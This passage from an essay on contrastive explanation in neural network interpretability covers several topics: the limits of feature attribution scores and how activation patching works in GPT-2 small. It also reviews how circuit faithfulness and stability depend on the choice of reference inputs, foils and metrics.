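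These cases have the same function, actual values and alternatives, so no rule that uses only those can separate them. Adding defaults separates them, because a drink normally contains no poison, so there was nothing for the antidote to prevent. Schaffer says the most promising case for thinking that causal notions require defaults is Hall's use of them to separate structures that standard causal models do not distinguish.

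A contrastivist can reply that the example uses an odd reference, a poisoned drink with no antidote. If the reference is an ordinary drink with neither poison nor antidote, the man survives in both cases and there is no difference to explain. On this view, defaults help people choose a sensible question but don't affect its answer. If the poisoned drink is kept as the reference, the antidote's Shapley value of 1/2 is correct, even though the comparison is strange.

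The reply seems adequate for attribution scores, because nobody expects a scoring method to take into account what is normal. It is less convincing as an account of the word "cause", since people seem to reject the antidote as a cause even when they understand that it would have neutralized the poison.

### What a score implies about nearby inputs

A reader who knows both alternatives can still misunderstand what a feature's score implies. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether someone can infer from a feature's score alone how the network would respond to nearby values of that feature. They consider methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. Linearity here means that if a function is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends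 only on its own function.

Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem relies on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the reference, or at least part of the reference distribution, lies outside the neighbourhood that the reader cares about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any way we choose inside the neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. They think that neural networks of reasonable size normally satisfy the second assumption.

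Suppose the reader wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, and uses some test based on the score to decide. Let the test's specificity be its lowest probability of being right about any rising model, and its sensitivity be its lowest probability of being right about any falling one. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no test based on the score has a better guarantee than a coin.

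A one-feature example shows why. Let the input be x = 1 and the reference x = 0, and compare two functions. The first is f(x) = x. The second rises steadily from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in each. But at the input, the first function is rising and the second is falling. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both.

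The score of 1 is correct for both functions because it compares x = 1 with x = 0, but the reader had a different question, which was how x = 1 compares with something like x = 1.1. The theorem limits what one can infer from a score, even if everyone uses the same method. It isn't about disagreement between attribution methods, though Sarpong and Commey take it to show that such disagreement is mathematically unavoidable.

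The theorem is also about the worst case, so it doesn't show how misleading scores are for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of functions with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were little better than guessing at predicting which direction of change would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

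Simpler methods, such as the slope at the actual input, could do better on simple tabular data. The slope is reliable for small enough changes because it doesn't depend on a distant reference. On images, every method performed close to chance, but that test treated single pixels as features, and one pixel may have so little effect that there is little to predict.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. If an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help, the bank can run the model with that income. Once the right input alternative is stated, the attribution score is unnecessary.

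### What a complete question has to include

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report when publishing attribution scores, though they don't present it as an agreed standard. The checklist includes most of the choices discussed so far.

| Item | What to report | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the model and the output number being explained | logit, probability or logit difference |
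| 2 | what counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling | whether the second sensor is one feature or two |
| 3 | the reference or reference distribution | which input the actual one is compared with |
| 4 | how the method fills in missing features | marginal or conditional scores |
| 5 | the path, or the combinations of features it tries | 1/2 or 1/3 for x₁ in x₁x₂² |
| 6 | which axioms the method satisfies | for example, whether the scores add up |
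| 7 | the number of samples or steps, and the uncertainty | how much of a score is sampling error |
| 8 | whether scores change after randomizing the network's weights or training labels | whether they depend on what it learned |
| 9 | measures of faithfulness and stability | how well the scores match its behaviour |
| 10 | known weaknesses in this setting | where readers should be careful |

The checklist has no separate item for the foil, which would have to go under item 1. In Sarpong and Commey's completed example for an image classifier, the output is the logit of the predicted class and the reference is a blurred image. The example covers all ten items but names no foil. Explaining why the network chose that class rather than another would require a different set of scores, so a separate item for the foil would be useful.

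Sarpong and Commey also suggest checks for when two methods disagree. Researchers should confirm that the methods explain the same output with the same features, compare their references and their treatment of missing features, and measure the approximation error. If none of these explains the disagreement, they can report it as substantive. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients would pass all these checks on x₁x₂² and still disagree, because the checks omit item 5. Elsewhere, the survey does include the path among the things methods must share before their disagreement is informative.

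Sarpong and Commey classify items 1 to 3 as part of the question and items 4 to 7 as part of the method. The alarm example is a reason to move items 4 and 5 into the question. Removing a sensor's signal and adding it to the reference measure different quantities, so more computation will not make their results, 0 and 1, agree. Items 7 to 10 are different because they concern how accurate or useful a score is, not what it measures.

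Two people who agree on the foil and on items 1 to 5, including any rule for passing scores back through the layers, will get the same numbers if they calculate exactly. The credit rule and the list of features are therefore missing parts of the question, not evidence that the answer depends on context. But they aren't alternatives to anything that happened, so a contrastivist can't claim that stating the alternatives was enough to specify the question.

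Context still helps decide which rule is worth using, even when everyone wants to know why an alarm sounded rather than staying silent. An engineer who wants to disconnect a sensor should remove its signal from the actual input. A colleague who wants to know whether one sensor can set off the alarm without the other should add that sensor's signal to the reference. Two manufacturers splitting the cost of a false alarm need shares that add up to the whole, and may well disagree about whether a battery counts as a separate part.

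## Alternatives inside the network: activation patching

Feature attribution divides credit among parts of the input. The standard experiment for finding which parts of the network were responsible for an output is activation patching. An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that a component of the network computes during a run. Researchers save an activation from one run, write it over the corresponding activation in another run, and measure how the output changes. This is close to a direct application of Schaffer's test, because the researchers must supply an alternative to the cause and usually supply one to the effect as well.

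### Mary, John and a borrowed activation

The language model GPT-2 small normally continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The obvious foil is "John". Models of this type, called transformers, process text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and an MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. To find out whether a particular head is a reason for "Mary" rather than "John", a researcher can take four steps:

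1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logits of "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on an altered prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and save the head's activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the head's activation with the saved one and let the later layers recompute.
4. See how far Mary's lead over John has fallen.

Let a be the head's activation in the original run and a\* its activation in the altered run. The experiment tests whether the model output "Mary" rather than "John" because the head's activation was a rather than a\*. Patching one head seldom reverses the output, so researchers usually report how far the patch moves it, as a fraction of the difference between the two runs. If "Mary" leads "John" by 3 on the original prompt and trails by 3 on the altered one, a patch that leaves "Mary" leading by 1 has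 moved the output a third of the way.

The altered prompt serves as the reference input, and it has an advantage over a black image or a row of zeros. This kind of intervention sets a variable to a value it would actually take on some other input, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The patched run as a whole is still a hybrid, because it combines one head's response to the altered prompt with the rest of the network's response to the original.

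### What each altered prompt can reveal

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several ways to alter a sentence like this one. The table adapts that list to the Mary and John prompt.

| Names in the altered prompt | Expected continuation | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John | the recipient's name and its position |
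| John and Mary … Mary gave | John | the recipient's name, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | Alice | where the model represents the names |
| Mary and John … Alice gave | unclear | whether one of the names occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie gave | unclear | everything relevant to the task |

In the second row, the recipient is the first name in both prompts, so a head that tracks only the recipient's position will have the same activation in both runs, and patching it will change nothing. For the same reason, none of these prompts is good for finding the components that prepare the model to write a name at all.

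In practice, this choice affects which components patching finds. GPT-2 small has three "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) missed most of these heads when they altered only the second "John". When they altered the first two names instead, they found all three in almost every version of the experiment.

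Later researchers use this deliberately. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions with two kinds of altered prompt, one that changes which letter is correct and one that changes the content of the correct answer. It describes the altered prompt as essentially defining the task.

### Noise, probabilities and groups of layers

Some researchers add random noise to the model's representation of the important words instead of writing an altered prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They copied activations from the original run into the altered one and measured how much this restored the right answer. The MLPs around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL stood out clearly when the altered run used noise, but hardly at all when it used a different landmark. The peak was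 two to five times as high with noise.

Noise may give misleading results because it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. On prompts like the Mary and John one, the name movers normally give the recipient 58% of their attention on average. Noise split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%, whereas swapping the names preserved the pattern with the roles reversed. Noise also supplies no foil. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" makes "Rome" a natural alternative to "Paris", but a noisy prompt has no right answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to reuse "Rome" from the other experiment.

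They also varied the measure. The next table compares the total effect of patching MLPs at the last token of a landmark's name with the effect of patching them at the middle tokens.

| Altered prompt | Measure | Last token's effect relative to the middle tokens' |
|---|---|---|
| another landmark | probability | 4.33 times |
| another landmark | logit difference | 1.22 times |
| noise | probability | 1.74 times |
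| noise | logit difference | 0.77 times |

A researcher using noise would conclude that the last token mattered more if they measured probabilities, but that the middle tokens did if they measured logit differences. Both conclusions could be right, because the two measures involve different foils.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because a probability can't fall below zero. Some heads lower the right answer's logit, so copying their activations into the altered run should make that answer less likely. But "Mary" might already have a probability of only 3% in that run, which leaves little room for a fall. The logit difference can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that only damages the model can lower the foil's logit and so look like one that restores the fact.

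Results also depend on the number of layers patched together. Patching windows of three, five and ten layers had peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as large as the sum of the single-layer effects. A large joint effect is therefore not evidence that any one layer in the window matters much.

### Patching in either direction

The four steps above copy an activation from the altered run into the original one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. Denoising copies the original activation into the altered run to see whether this restores "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising tests which activations are necessary for the behaviour and denoising tests which are sufficient, and they warn that the two can give very different results. The smoke alarm example illustrates why, because noising resembles removing one sensor's signal from the input and denoising resembles adding it to the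 reference.

In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" if it receives both words. The altered prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the model's representation of "Peace" destroys the answer, so all three seem to matter. Denoising restores the answer only for the neuron, because the neuron's saved activation already contains the results of the earlier steps.

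Two researchers could therefore agree on the prompts, the fact and the foil and still name different components, but they would be explaining different events. A researcher who uses noising starts from the original prompt and explains why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John", while one who uses denoising starts from the altered prompt and, in effect, explains why it wrote "John" rather than "Mary". Both explanations are double contrasts, with the actual case and the alternative swapped.

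*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) takes a similar view. It uses 160 prompt pairs to examine how a 4-billion-parameter model chooses between short-term and long-term options, and it treats noising a preference switch in one direction as denoising the switch in the opposite direction. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, still uses the older description, labeling noising "necessity" and denoising "sufficiency". These labels are fine if a report also specifies which prompt the model was actually answering.

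### Testing a whole circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular task. Kevin Wang and colleagues identified one in GPT-2 small for prompts like the Mary and John one. To test it, they kept the circuit's activations and replaced the others with averages from prompts that contain three unrelated names. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that survives:

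$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference with only the circuit intact}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}} \times 100\%.$$

Their circuit scored 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in other ways and got some scores above 100% and others below 0%. The paper identifies six choices a researcher has to make, including whether to replace components or connections, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

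The circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order would have given them a substantially higher score.

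Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should test it by replacing connections. Other choices change what the circuit has to do. Replacing activations with zeros deletes everything they carry, so the circuit has to include whatever makes the model write a name at all. Replacing them with averages from similar prompts preserves what those prompts share, so the circuit only has to select the right name.

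Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose exact program they knew. It computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activations with zeros destroys that information, but replacing them with activations from another input doesn't, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under the first test. Three automatic search methods had seemed imperfect because earlier researchers ran them with activations from other inputs but compared the results with the circuit for zeros. Once Miller and colleagues used the same test for both, all three methods could recover the circuit perfectly.

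More recent results confirm that the choice of replacement matters. *CircuitKIT* (2026) presents a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, and reports twelve circuits from several model families. All twelve scored at least 0.91 out of 1 when the test used patching, but scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 when the test replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros. So a high score under one test doesn't predict a high score under another.

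### Backup heads

If researchers disable a name mover in GPT-2 small, other heads that normally contribute little begin to copy the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 3 to Mary's lead would reduce the lead by only 0.9. The head would look less important than it is, though researchers could probably still detect it.

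This is pre-emption, as with the second signaller who would have set the switch to local if the first had not. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that research on networks has inherited this and other known problems of counterfactual theories of causation. A test that changes one component at a time finds the name mover but not its backup, which shows up only after the name mover is disabled. If two components do the same job at the same time and either is enough, the test may find neither.

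He recommends, among other things, patching several components together and using both directions. Patching every combination is impossible, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads and so $2^{144}$ sets of them. Denoising helps when two components are active together, but it may not reveal a backup, because the backup was idle in the original run, from which its activation was saved.

Mueller also warns against assuming that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, she ducks because of it, and she survives because she ducked, but the boulder didn't cause her to survive. Similarly, one component of a network can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first having any overall effect on the output. A search that keeps only components with an overall effect may therefore omit steps that explain how the model computes its output.

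Mueller found such steps in a small model that continues numbered lists. An earlier circuit for predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3 contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but didn't show what activated it. When he explained the feature's activation instead of the model's output, he found earlier features that detect individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. He had in effect changed the fact and the foil from two tokens to two levels of activity inside the network.

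His argument is strong against testing components one at a time, but not against counterfactual tests in general, which he concludes are still the most practical option. He also acknowledges that nobody had yet shown two components of a large language model to be fully redundant while both are active. Usually each component adds something, so changing one has a measurable effect.

When backup heads can compensate for the patched head, a researcher can also specify what the other heads do. In the example above, letting them respond to the patch gives 0.9, which is how much the model would lose without the head. Holding them at their original activations gives 3, the head's full contribution. Halpern's definition similarly permits holding other features at their actual values. The foil and the two activations don't determine which of these quantities a researcher wants to know.

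### Two contrasts in a study of negation

A newer family of methods scores components without patching each one. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict which attention heads would improve a translation if their attention to a relevant word were increased. It ranks the heads using gradients, then checks the rankings by changing the heads' attention. Across seven tests, rankings based only on the correct word's probability had an average precision between 0.0008 and 0.36, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Rankings based on the correct word's lead over wrong alternatives, using the paper's recommended method, scored between 0.45 and 0.68.

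This is good evidence that the foil matters when the task is to choose between particular words. It doesn't show that explanations without a foil are wrong, because Maka and colleagues counted a translation as correct if the right word was more probable than the given alternatives, so the test itself had foils.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses alternatives for both the input and the output. It compares prompts with and without "not", and compares the logits of a right and a wrong answer. For the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", "mammal" would be right and "frog" wrong. Six models gave the right answer the higher logit on only 45% to 58% of such prompts, but adding "not" moved the logit difference towards the right answer in at least 95% of cases. Checking only which answer had the higher logit would have hidden the models' response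 to "not".

To find the components responsible, the researchers measured how much each one added to the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. They then subtracted the amount it added to the same difference in a reference run. If an MLP adds 2 to the logit of "mammal" minus the logit of "frog" when the prompt contains "not", and 0.5 when it doesn't, its score is 1.5. An MLP that adds the same amount in both runs scores zero, however large that amount is.

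Zhou and colleagues used two reference runs. The first used the prompt without "not". The second kept "not" but let some attention heads attend only to the current token and the first token, which carries no meaning. Copying activations from the first reference removes information about "not an amphibian" but also adds information about "an amphibian", and either change could reverse the answer. The second reference avoids this ambiguity because restricting attention only removes information. The researchers kept only the MLPs that scored in the top ten in both comparisons, so their conclusions depended less on either reference.

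In their patching experiments they also replaced several layers at once, because different layers may have overlapping functions. Mueller recommends this kind of precaution. They concluded that models mainly construct a representation of the negated idea, such as "solid" for "not gas", and to a lesser extent suppress the original idea. Attention outputs promoted words related to the negated idea in more than 80% of examples and suppressed words related to the original in more than 30%, with another language model judging which words were related.

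The evidence from the contrastive scores is weaker. When the researchers looked inside the selected MLPs for about 20 examples, they found interpretable features that promoted a suitable answer in only 8 of those examples. Naming both alternatives helped them decide where to look, but often didn't give them an explanation they could understand.

### Whether results carry over to other prompts

Two researchers will get the same result from a patch, apart from rounding, if they agree on the model, both prompts, the fact, the foil, the component, the direction, the measure and whether later components may respond. But researchers seldom care about a single pair of prompts. To learn how GPT-2 finds the recipient of a gift, for example, they average over many pairs and keep the components with the largest effects.

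*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that a component's importance varies between inputs even when researchers measure it exactly. Averages over limited samples still vary somewhat, and a cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a different circuit. Researchers often measure this instability by dividing the number of components or connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which uses circuits to change models' behaviour, and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, both report this overlap.

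| Work | What varied between searches | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| *CircuitSteer* | sample of contrasting examples | 0.58–0.77 |
| *CircuitKIT* | random seed | 0.80–0.92 |
| *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* | random seed and subset of prompts | 0.8–1.0 |

These figures come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which method is most reliable. Low overlap may also matter less than it seems. *CircuitSteer* uses each circuit to calculate a vector that it adds to the model's activations. These vectors were nearly the same across samples (a similarity of 0.90 to 0.97 out of 1), even though many of the circuits' connections differed.

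Newer methods try to separate the stable parts of a circuit from the rest. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on random subsets of the examples and combines the resulting circuits by voting on each component, which guarantees stability under limited changes to the dataset. *CIRCUS* (2026) instead varies the researcher's settings and sorts connections into core, contingent and noise by how often they recur. It was tested only on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and short factual prompts.

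More examples of the same kind won't help if different prompts use different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a search method that gives more consistent circuits across samples from the same set of prompts. But it finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits for the same task, and recommends searching for each template's circuit separately.

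The circuit for Mary and John has a milder version of this problem. Miller and colleagues found that it was consistently more faithful when the recipient was named second ("John and Mary … John") than when she was named first. Even with the method fixed, the middle half of the faithfulness scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points.

Patching results are therefore stable for a fully specified pair of prompts, and often fairly stable for new samples of similar prompts, but researchers can't assume that they hold for another template. Northcott's requirement of uniformity applies here as it does to foils, so researchers who make a claim about how a model finds the recipient have to specify which sentences it covers, perhaps even whether Mary comes before John.
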